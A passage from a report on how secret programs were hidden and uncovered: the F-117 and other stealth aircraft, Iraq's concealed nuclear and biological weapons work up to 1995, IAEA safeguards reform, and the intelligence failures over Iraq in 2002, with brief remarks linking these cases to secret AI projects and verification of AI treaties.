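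Brown and Perry kept to that limit for the rest of the session. They refused to say whether Lockheed was involved, because naming a contractor would tell outsiders where to look. When a reporter asked about a published claim that three test aircraft had crashed because of their unorthodox shape, Perry replied that the report was incorrect. His answer was probably accurate, since the known losses were the two Have Blue aircraft and both had mechanical causes, but it left the impression that nothing had gone wrong. When asked whether any aircraft had crashed at all, Brown declined to discuss the test program.

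Brown and Perry gave Congress a practical reason for the announcement. Annual funding had grown perhaps a hundredfold since the program began, and each year more officials, contractors and legislators had to know about it. Perry thought the program would inevitably be exposed within months and feared that a series of competing news stories would reveal technical details. Brown rejected a "no comment" because he thought it amounted to confirmation, and he refused to deceive the public to discredit the story. General Richard Ellis, who commanded the country's strategic bombers, had asked for such a deception, arguing that giving the Soviets years of warning about a new weapon would doom it.

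The House subcommittee that investigated did not believe Brown. It concluded that the press conference was meant to make the administration look good in an election year, and that official confirmation had helped Moscow far more than unconfirmed rumors could. Its chairman, Samuel Stratton, was a Democrat like President Carter, so party hostility does not explain the finding. *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980) reported Schemmer's testimony that a high-level Defense Department official had leaked the story to him. Perry had offered him an update on 18 August and seemed anxious to see it in print by the 21st. The subcommittee could not establish whether the administration had also planted the earlier stories, and Carter denied that it had.

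The new line held reasonably well. Most of the discussion in 1980 was about a future bomber, but Lockheed was already building the F-117, which the government did not acknowledge until 1988.

### What leaked about the F-117

The press knew of a stealth fighter well before 1988. *Stealth Technology*, a newspaper article written while the B-1B bomber was still on order, mentioned reports that the Air Force was developing one. *What You Don't See Is What You Get* described at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters costing about $40 million to $50 million apiece. The number was accurate, as Lockheed had delivered 52 by the time of the unveiling. The price was less than half the $106.2 million the Pentagon later gave, though that figure included development.

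The public still did not know the aircraft's shape in 1986, when the Testor Corporation sold a plastic model kit of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter". The number was a natural guess, since the Air Force had skipped from F-18 to F-20. Some members of Congress complained that a toy company was selling what they were not allowed to see, but the kit revealed little that was correct. It was smooth and curved, whereas the real aircraft had flat panels and sharp edges, so it would have misled anyone who studied it for clues about radar performance.

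Some of the confusion may have been deliberate. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) carried an *Aviation Week* report that the Pentagon and the CIA were running a disinformation program covering 15 to 20 projects, including the stealth fighter and bomber. The report relied on unnamed officials, and nothing connects the program to the model kit. If the report was accurate, it gave foreign analysts a reason to distrust even true press stories.

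On 11 July 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot. Armed guards sealed off the site, and the Air Force would not identify the aircraft. Reporters inferred from the secrecy that the wreck was something unusual. That summer a House subcommittee questioned Lockheed about classified documents the company could not account for. A second fatal crash followed in Nevada in October 1987.

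Lockheed's production workers also exposed the program. By the autumn of 1988 a group of them had sued the company, saying that hazardous materials used on the aircraft had made them ill, and a court case needs an account of what people were working with and where. The Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing* (1988) listed the lawsuit alongside the crashes as a cause of the eroding secrecy.

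### What the Soviet Union knew

The best evidence of what Moscow had learned comes from American intelligence assessments, which are partly guesswork. In 1984 the CIA felt certain that the Soviet Union had had no true stealth program in the 1970s. This suggests that Moscow either had not learned how well the American tests were going or did not think the results worth copying. The agency thought Soviet research had probably intensified in the early 1980s "because of the obvious high US interest". It expected the first results to be coatings on existing aircraft and missiles, which would cut their frontal radar cross section by a factor of ten. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of cross section, a radar would still detect them at more than half the original distance.

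Soviet authors relied heavily on the Western press. One article, in a CIA translation, cited press reports for its view that stealth research was still experimental. An analyst who depended on such reports could easily have missed that a squadron was already flying the F-117. *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), a CIA study of how the Soviets used the Western press, examined the sources that Soviet publications cited. The journalist Bill Sweetman accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. The CIA study concluded that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding of U.S. stealth programs" and might have reached the prototype stage themselves.

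That conclusion deserves some caution. Citations show only what Soviet authors could mention in print, not what their spies or satellites had collected, and even a good understanding drawn from the press would have included the press's mistakes. The prediction about prototypes also did not visibly come true. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later, and the Russian firm Sukhoi did not show a stealth fighter prototype until 2009.

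The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), a 30-page special estimate that the government released in 1999, is a fuller American assessment. The intelligence agencies restricted it so tightly that Nall (1985), in *Distribution of SNIE on the Soviet Reactions to Stealth*, argued over whether the Defense Department should get 37 copies or 50. The United States was evidently anxious to hide what it thought the Soviets knew about its aircraft, as well as the aircraft themselves.

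The Soviets could have suspected that the United States was working on stealth technology by 1979 at the latest, when newspapers wrote about an invisible bomber based on a published government statement. Brown confirmed the work in August 1980. It is not known when Moscow became sure of the F-117 in particular, or whether it ever had a source inside Lockheed or at the Nevada bases.

### Why the Air Force stopped hiding it

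By 1988 secrecy was making the F-117 less useful, because a squadron that flew only at night from a closed range could not train properly with the units it would have to operate alongside in a war. Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988) reported that this was the Pentagon's main stated reason for the unveiling, since the Air Force needed to fly the aircraft in daylight. Defense officials also mentioned the B-2 stealth bomber, which the Air Force planned to display on 22 November. Daytime flights were under way by mid-December, according to Los Angeles Times' *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988).

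Eight years earlier, Brown had told reporters it was hard to believe that things could be operational for very long without something getting out. Every additional base and exercise adds people who have to know about the aircraft and others who happen to see it.

Politics partly determined the exact date. The Pentagon had planned a briefing for early October, backed by Vice President George Bush's presidential campaign and Nevada senator Chic Hecht's reelection campaign. Leading Democrats objected, and some in the Air Force reportedly did too. In 1980 Ronald Reagan, then the Republican candidate, had accused Brown of revealing a closely held secret for electoral reasons, and the Democrats warned that they would quote Reagan's accusation. The Pentagon shelved the briefing and showed the aircraft two days after the election.

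Even then, the Air Force released only one photograph and refused to discuss the aircraft's cost, dimensions, speed, combat role or materials. The picture showed the aircraft at an oblique angle, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. Five months later, the magazine obtained a grainy telephoto image that revealed the full outline and the sweep of the wings. In December 1989, the F-117 flew its first combat mission, in the invasion of Panama. The next official release came in April 1990 and gave the aircraft's dimensions and a total program cost of $6.26 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Tab* (1990). The Pentagon still would not say how visible the aircraft was on radar.

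### Other stealth aircraft

The United States kept at least two experimental stealth aircraft secret until after they stopped flying. Northrop's Tacit Blue tested whether a stealthy aircraft could carry a surveillance radar close to a front line. It was retired in 1985 and stayed secret for another 11 years. McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, developed Bird of Prey with $67 million of company money, so the aircraft had no line in the defense budget that could raise questions. Boeing revealed it in 2002, three years after its last flight, once its design methods had become common in the industry.

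| Aircraft | Start | First flight | Public disclosure | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | November 1978 | June 1981 | November 1988, by announcement | 10 years |
| Tacit Blue | December 1976 | February 1982 | April 1996, by announcement | 19 years |
| Bird of Prey | 1992 | September 1996 | 2002, by announcement | About 10 years |
| Modified helicopter | Unknown | Unknown | May 2011, by a crash | Unknown |

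The concealment times for Tacit Blue and Bird of Prey are minimums, because nobody discovered these aircraft. Their owners revealed them after deciding they no longer needed the secret, and might otherwise have kept it for many more years. An average of concealment times therefore has to count Tacit Blue as "at least 19 years". An AI company that holds back a finished model can also choose when to reveal it, unless somebody leaks it first.

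The F-117 is harder to classify. Well before November 1988, an attentive newspaper reader knew that it probably existed, so its existence stayed hidden for less than ten years. Ten years is again a minimum for how long its shape and radar performance stayed hidden. Tacit Blue and Bird of Prey were also much easier to hide, because each was a single test aircraft that never had to join a squadron, train with other units or fly over enemy territory.

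In May 2011 American commandos raiding Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, lost a modified Black Hawk when it came down in the compound. They blew up the wreck, but the tail section survived outside the wall, and photographs of it appeared in the press almost at once. Aviation writers, including Sweetman, concluded from its unusual shape and covered rotor hub that it came from a helicopter built to evade radar. The Air Force had been able to guard a crash site at Bakersfield in 1986, but it could not do so in Pakistan, so the United States did not get to choose when the helicopter became known. A Yugoslav missile unit had also shot down an F-117 in March 1999 and recovered the wreckage. The aircraft's existence had long been public by then, but its materials were still worth studying.

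More recent disclosures have followed the pattern of 1980. In September 2020 the Air Force's head of acquisition, Will Roper, said that a full-scale demonstrator for the next fighter had already flown, but would not say who had built it. President Trump announced that fighter, the Boeing F-47, in March 2025. Officials showed only artists' renderings, but the Air Force chief of staff said that experimental aircraft had been flying for five years and had logged hundreds of hours.

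The F-117 is still flying. The Air Force retired it from combat in 2008 but has contracted to maintain it for testing and training until at least 2034, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-117 Nighthawk*. The service has also acknowledged plans to certify its newest tanker, the KC-46, to refuel the F-117.

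## Programs missed by inspectors and satellites: Iraq up to 1995

Iraq had accepted inspection of its nuclear work, whereas the United States never promised to let anyone inspect its stealth aircraft. In 1969 Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. During the 1980s Iraq built up a nuclear weapons program that neither the inspectors nor foreign intelligence services understood until after the 1991 Gulf War.

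Iraq's program is a case of *concealment from verification*, in which a state accepts inspection of the sites it declares and does its forbidden work elsewhere. Inspections can even help the state hide that work, because a clean report on the declared sites can be mistaken for evidence about the whole country. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, who had both served on the teams that uncovered the program, described Iraq as the first known NPT member to use the treaty as cover for an all-out weapons effort.

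### What inspectors checked before 1991

IAEA safeguards covered declared nuclear material rather than whole sites. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, inspectors therefore visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who led one of the postwar teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Routine inspections left out the rest because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

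The IAEA could request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but it had never done so anywhere. Davis and Kay found no record of any NPT member asking for one in Iraq or offering evidence to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so they would probably have turned down a tip. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blamed the whole international community for assuming that states would keep their treaty promises. Baute directed the IAEA's Iraq office, so he had some reason to spread the blame, but member states had designed the system and accepted its limits.

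The system did better with declared material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that no state had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq may be an exception, since it disclosed in 1995 that it had tried to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. It had also put uranium into a display model of a fuel bundle and secretly produced about 3 grams of plutonium, far less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon.

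### The program after Osirak

Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor at Tuwaitha, in 1981. Jaffer Dhia Jaffar, a British-trained physicist who seems to have run the weapons program, told inspectors that Iraq had obeyed every rule until then and began its secret work because of the attack. This account was convenient for Iraq because it put the blame on Israel. Davis and Kay concluded that Iraq's real intentions for Osirak were unknown.

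A reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb. After the attack, Iraq turned to the other bomb material, highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are almost identical chemically, so enrichment methods rely mainly on the small difference in their weights.

In 1982 Iraqi scientists started work on several methods of enriching uranium. They later gave up on gaseous diffusion, which the United States had used on a huge scale, partly because they expected the purchases to attract attention. They concentrated on electromagnetic separation, using machines called calutrons. Davis and Kay estimated that the whole program, which had the cover name Petrochemical-3, employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. They put its cost at perhaps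 $5 billion to $10 billion.

### How a calutron works, and why analysts ignored it

A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them with a high voltage and sends them through a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet, which bends their path into a circle. For a given voltage and magnetic field, the circle's radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238 follows a slightly wider circle than the lighter uranium-235. The masses differ by about 1.3 percent, so the radii differ by about 0.6 percent. The larger Iraqi machines had a radius of one meter, which puts the two beams about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle, far enough for separate collectors to catch them.

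But a beam carries very little material. Iraq designed its ion sources, the parts that produce the beam, for a current of 150 milliamps. Such a beam carries about 32 grams of uranium a day, of which only about 0.2 grams is uranium-235. Even with perfect collection, nearly 200 of these beams would have to run nonstop for a year to gather 15 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb.

The United States built calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War but stopped using them to make bomb material once gaseous diffusion worked. American analysts therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq was using such a slow and inefficient method, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a September 1991 newspaper report. Davis and Kay considered this a major intelligence error and said that the IAEA and independent experts had made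 it too. Some experts still found the calutron program hard to believe after inspectors began to uncover it.

Calutrons were inefficient, as the analysts said, but Iraq could use them anyway because it had large hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time and a government willing to pay. Its engineers also improved the wartime design with microprocessors and fiber optics, which let them keep the machines running more than half the time.

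Using an obsolete method also helped Iraq keep the program secret. The United States had declassified much of the technology, and a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) called it the enrichment process most completely described in the scientific literature. No export controls covered the materials or parts. Even the magnets, which weighed more than 50 tons each, came partly from abroad. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores from a European foundry in a crude shape to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi plants machined them to their final form. Davis and Kay left open whether the quantities alone should have alerted intelligence services.

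Iraq was less careful with its gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders it was developing as a second route. Export controls covered the special steel and some of the machines needed to make them, but Iraq easily bought both from many Western suppliers. Several machines came with fittings made specifically for centrifuge parts. The eighth UN inspection report said that some manufacturers might not have been aware of where their goods were going, "but the intermediaries certainly were."

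### What the satellites and target lists missed

On 16 January 1991, just before the air war began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. UN inspectors eventually found more than 20 and described 16 of them as main facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The most important missing site was Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, where Iraq was building its first industrial calutron plant. The plant was large enough to see from above, with a main process building of about 80 by 120 meters and two buildings beside it that held more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers. During the war, analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. It had no air defenses or rings of fences, because the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone. Power arrived through an underground cable. Only 8 of a planned 70 calutrons were working,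 so the plant probably did not yet use as much power or give off as much heat as a full-scale factory.

The Iraqis drew attention to the site. After an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Allied bombers soon destroyed the site and identical buildings at Ash Sharqat in the north, without knowing what the buildings were for.

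Other sites escaped bombing, including Al Furat, the centrifuge plant, because it "was thought during the war to be a general industrial facility", Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* reports that several warehouses and burial sites for nuclear material and equipment also went untouched. Satellites had photographed buildings whose purpose analysts could not work out, as they would have at Biopreparat's institutes.

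### How the nuclear program came out in 1991

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far more power than they had before the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the others and helped the IAEA. In principle inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq and stop all traffic in and out of a site.

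Thorne wrote that the press had speculated for years about secret Iraqi work but that nobody had hard information. Before the inspections began, national intelligence services suspected a secret enrichment program, but they were looking for the wrong machine, the centrifuge. Tracing the suspected centrifuge program was one of the first IAEA team's main tasks.

The first team arrived on 14 May 1991. At Tuwaitha it found that the Iraqis had further damaged some buildings after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets but did not realize it was a calutron plant. In an oral history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, one participant recalls that the group came back from Tarmiya saying it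 was a chemical plant with no nuclear connection.

While the team was still in Iraq, an Iraqi engineer defected. He reportedly drove up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum (*Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). He described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. People who had worked on the Manhattan Project's calutrons then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the size of the site's power supply made sense.

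The defector was reliable about what he had seen himself, including calutron equipment that inspectors later found. He also said Iraq had a hidden stock of enriched uranium, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he had only heard about this from others. The story seems to have been badly exaggerated. A bomb needs many kilograms of uranium enriched to around 90 percent, and Iraq later declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams enriched to an average of 4 percent, and less than a gram above 10 percent.

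The defector may not have been the first source. Before the war, Iraq held foreign hostages near some of its nuclear sites. Analysts found uranium particles on the hostages' clothing, and the Australian foreign ministry, DFAT, says these first revealed that Iraq had enriched uranium. The hostages went home in December 1990, about five months before the engineer defected. American officials reportedly did not consider the particles conclusive until the engineer explained them. If the particles were the first evidence, suspicion of the calutron program dates from the winter of 1990–91 at the earliest, eight or nine years after the program started.

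Satellites became much more useful once analysts knew what to look for. As soon as the first team had left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were parts of calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha and driving them away. On 23 June the second team followed the equipment to a military base at Abu Gharaib. Guards kept the inspectors out, so they could only photograph crates through the fence and listen to heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the base was empty.

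On 28 June the team went unannounced to a transport compound at Al Fallujah. Guards refused to let them through the gate but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw trucks leaving through the back. Two inspectors drove around the compound, caught up with nearly a hundred vehicles and photographed the magnets. Iraqi security men fired at the two inspectors and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. When the UN demanded to see the convoy, the Iraqis assembled a different one and let the inspectors spend two days documenting it.

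On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programs and to producing a little plutonium. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. But it still denied that any of this was for weapons.

The evidence on weapons came from two buildings in central Baghdad. On 23 September, acting on intelligence, inspectors led by David Kay found reports on an implosion bomb, the type that compresses its core with explosives. The next day they found Petrochemical-3's procurement and personnel records across the street from hotels where inspection teams had been staying for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the parking lot for four days. The inspectors had hidden documents and computer disks in their clothes and read some of the papers to headquarters by telephone in case they lost them. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna.

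Iraq acknowledged weapons research in October. Thorne writes that it made its admission about Al Atheer, the weapons design center, on the 21st, but Baute writes that Iraq denied the center's role until 1995. Thorne's account is probably better, because he wrote only months after the event and gives an exact date.

Exposing the program required more than one source. The engineer explained what the buildings were for, satellites tracked the equipment, and inspectors obtained evidence that Iraq could not explain away. The program had stayed hidden for about nine years, from the first calutron work in 1982 to the July declaration.

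### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Estimates of how long Iraq would have needed vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times commentary, July 1991 | Before the end of 1991 | A full-scale nuclear test |
| Davis and Kay | 18 to 30 months | Enough material for one bomb |
| Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group | Late 1993 | A finished weapon, if nobody had detected the program |

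The first estimate is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found. Iraq had barely enriched any uranium, and it had not yet developed a practical implosion system. It was having trouble with the detonators and the capacitors that fire them.

Iraq would have had to speed up the work considerably to meet even the estimate of 18 to 30 months. It began installing calutrons at Tarmiya in January 1990, at a rate of about one a month. At that rate the remaining 62 would have taken another five years, though 17 were already in assembly when the war began. If it had run as designed, the full plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have gotten all 70 machines to perform that well, but they were impressed by its engineers.

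Iraq could have taken a shorter route by trying to make a single bomb from its reactor fuel, which contained about 50 pounds (23 kilograms) of weapons-grade uranium under safeguards. But inspectors would probably have noticed that the fuel was gone at one of their twice-yearly visits. Tarmiya would have given Iraq a continuing supply that inspectors were not tracking.

### The growth media

Iraq hid its biological weapons for longer, including four years when UNSCOM's inspectors were in the country. It first denied ever having had an offensive program. In 1991 it admitted only to military research with anthrax and the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lethal Ambition*.

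The program had in fact gone well beyond research. By the end of 1986, scientists at the Muthanna chemical weapons complex were expanding their work to produce botulinum toxin on a pilot scale, and in mid-1987 the group moved to Salman Pak, according to the United Nations (2005). The program later used a large factory called Al Hakam. Iraq told inspectors that Al Hakam made single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes, a cover story that explained the fermenters, as Biopreparat's had.

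UNSCOM got around the cover story by counting supplies. Bacteria are grown in nutrients called growth media. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to compare the amount of growth media Iraq had imported with what it had used and what was left. Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage but could not account for about 20 more, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the missing amount at 17 tonnes.

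In December 1994 UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel provided papers showing that the British company Oxoid had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s, according to intelligence experts cited in a newspaper report that the news agency JTA summarized. Each sale could have been innocent, since hospitals use growth media to identify infections.

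Iraq claimed that its hospitals had used the missing tonnes of growth media, but the quantities were far too large for hospitals and the media were the wrong types. The equipment at Al Hakam also had features a feed factory would not need. Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the program, told CNN in 2003 that he had been instructed to describe Al Hakam as peaceful and that the inspectors "were not fooled".

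Around 1 July 1995 Iraq gave in and admitted to Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, that it had produced quantities of deadly agents in the late 1980s, including a strain of anthrax, as Usborne reported for The Independent. It still did not admit to putting any of them into weapons. The Security Council had been reviewing the oil embargo on Iraq, and the admission apparently led the Council to put off any thought of lifting it, according to *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995).

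### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

On 8 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had been in charge of developing and producing all of Iraq's banned weapons. People often credit his defection with exposing the biological program, and some accounts credit it with exposing Iraq's weapons programs in general.

Iraq's biological and nuclear programs had both been at least partly exposed before Kamel defected. Iraq admitted to producing biological agents about five weeks before he left. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry says UNSCOM had concluded even earlier, from inspections and interviews, that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong. Baute writes that inspectors had broadly uncovered the nuclear program years before the defection.

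Even so, the defection produced much new information. Iraq withdrew its latest biological declaration and admitted to a far larger program, including weaponization, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It also dropped a threat to end its cooperation with UNSCOM. On 20 August, as Ekeus was on his way to Baghdad airport, Iraqi officials diverted him to a chicken farm they said belonged to Kamel. There he found a large collection of documents, computer disks and videos. The Independent reported that inspectors noticed they were surprisingly clean for things stored on a chicken farm. The government had probably put them there so it could blame Kamel for hiding them.

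Ekeus did not meet Kamel in Amman until the evening of 22 August, two days after the visit to the farm. The most valuable documents therefore came from the Iraqi government, not from what Kamel told UNSCOM. Officials expected him to reveal their secrets, so they had much less reason to keep them and wanted to confess first.

The papers led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and the nuclear program. According to the United Nations (1997), they included several hundred pages on the role of Iraq's intelligence service in the nuclear work, which Iraqi officials denied until inspectors showed them copies. Inspectors could also now talk to the scientists involved instead of an official spokesman.

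The inspectors regarded Kamel's defection as a turning point, and UNSCOM (1999) divided all of its disarmament work into the periods before and after it. UNSCOM (1995) had already acknowledged that the new information contradicted some of its own assessments as well as Iraq's declarations. Import records had shown that there was a biological weapons program, and the defection showed how large and advanced it was.

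Kamel also told Ekeus that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, and that he had ordered its chemical weapons destroyed. Governments paid less attention to these statements than to the evidence of earlier deception, and this contributed to the mistaken judgement in 2003 that Iraq still had such weapons.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's nuclear program, followed by problems with inspections in North Korea, convinced the IAEA that it needed to look for undeclared plants as well as check declared ones. In 1993 it began a reform known as Programme 93+2. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, but others needed a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board approved the protocol's model text in May 1997.

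States that accept the protocol must also declare to the IAEA the other buildings at their nuclear sites, their uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and trade in listed nuclear goods. Inspectors can visit the declared places at 24 hours' notice. They can also request access to other locations, initially to take environmental samples such as swabs of dust, which may contain particles like those on the hostages' clothing. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

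Baute argued that with these powers, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, because they could have entered those buildings and taken samples. Tarmiya is a harder case because it was far from any declared nuclear site, and DFAT doubts that traditional safeguards would ever have found it. The protocol would have let inspectors in, but they would first have needed a reason to go there.

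According to Baker, that reason usually comes from national intelligence agencies, and the IAEA has no comparable way to search a whole country itself. The IAEA's willingness to use such tips, which began with the 1991 inspections, therefore mattered as much as the new legal powers. This arrangement can still fail if the agencies have no tips to give, and in the 1980s they had none about Iraq's calutrons.

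The protocol's record is hard to judge. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under it. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, but it is also voluntary, so a government planning such a plant can decline to join. The IAEA does not certify that a state with only the older type of safeguards agreement has no undeclared nuclear plants.

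## Hidden weapons that did not exist: Iraq in 2003

American intelligence missed a large Iraqi nuclear program in the 1980s. In 2002 it made the opposite error, a *false alarm*, in which a government believes in a hidden program that does not exist. A false alarm can have a date of first suspicion and even a date of confirmation, although the program never started or had ended long before.

A government that becomes quicker to suspect hidden programs will miss fewer of them, but it will also raise more false alarms unless its evidence improves. Either error can do great harm. The false alarm over Iraq helped to start a war, and one over a rival's secret AI project might set off a race.

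### What the 2002 estimate claimed

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never devoted one to Iraq's weapons programs, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They finished the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), within weeks.

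After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004. The table compares the estimate with the group's findings in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the other chapters of its report (Iraq Survey Group, 2004).

| Subject | The estimate | The Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Iraq ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
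| Chemical | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, much of it added in the past year | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Biological | Iraq had an active program, mostly larger than before the Gulf War, with mobile factories | Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no sign of a weapons program after 1996, or of mobile factories |
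| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN limit of 150 kilometers, and perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the limit, but no sign of Scuds |

The Survey Group could search more thoroughly than earlier inspectors because Iraq was under occupation and its leaders were in custody. Its head, Charles Duelfer, had expected to find more weapons, according to PBS (2004). But Iraq had too much conventional ammunition for the team to examine all of it, and many of the prisoners had reason to lie. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's caveat that there was a small possibility that weapons remained. The Survey Group also found that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his arsenal once UN sanctions ended, and that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months.

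The agencies admitted in the estimate that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's work. They blamed this on Iraqi deception and judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of what was there. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was published three days later and left out some of the caution. It began "Iraq has continued", where the classified text had "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programs.

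### Curveball

President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been wrong. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments. It traced the claim about mobile germ factories almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball.

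A foreign intelligence agency questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign agency would not let American officers question him. The Pentagon's collectors did not try to check his credibility, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts believed him because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, but this showed only that he knew how such a factory could work, as a chemical engineer might.

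There were warning signs that Curveball was unreliable. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service said that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Photographs of the site he had described showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took, but analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to fool satellites.

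The estimate attributed the mobile factories to several sources, but the other three had supplied only one report each. Pentagon officials had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so it went into the estimate. Another took back his story after the war.

That autumn, a CIA division chief asked the foreign service for access to Curveball. By his account, its representative told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. One of the division chief's subordinates argued at a heated meeting on 19 December that nobody should rely on Curveball, but the CIA's germ weapons analyst prevailed. The division chief says he then warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, but McLaughlin told the Commission he did not remember hearing any specific doubts. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of the doubts about Curveball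 before he described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reporting until May 2004.

Curveball's false story also affected the estimate of chemical weapons, which looked separate from the judgment about germ weapons. A senior analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little left. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

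### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum-alloy tubes. The CIA thought they were meant as rotors for gas centrifuges, and the estimate treated them as the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its ability to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's main centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely casings for 81-millimeter artillery rockets.

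The agencies could have resolved this dual-use problem by comparing the tubes with those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The two had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same material. The Army's experts on conventional weapons called rockets a highly unlikely use for the tubes without knowing the rocket's dimensions. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

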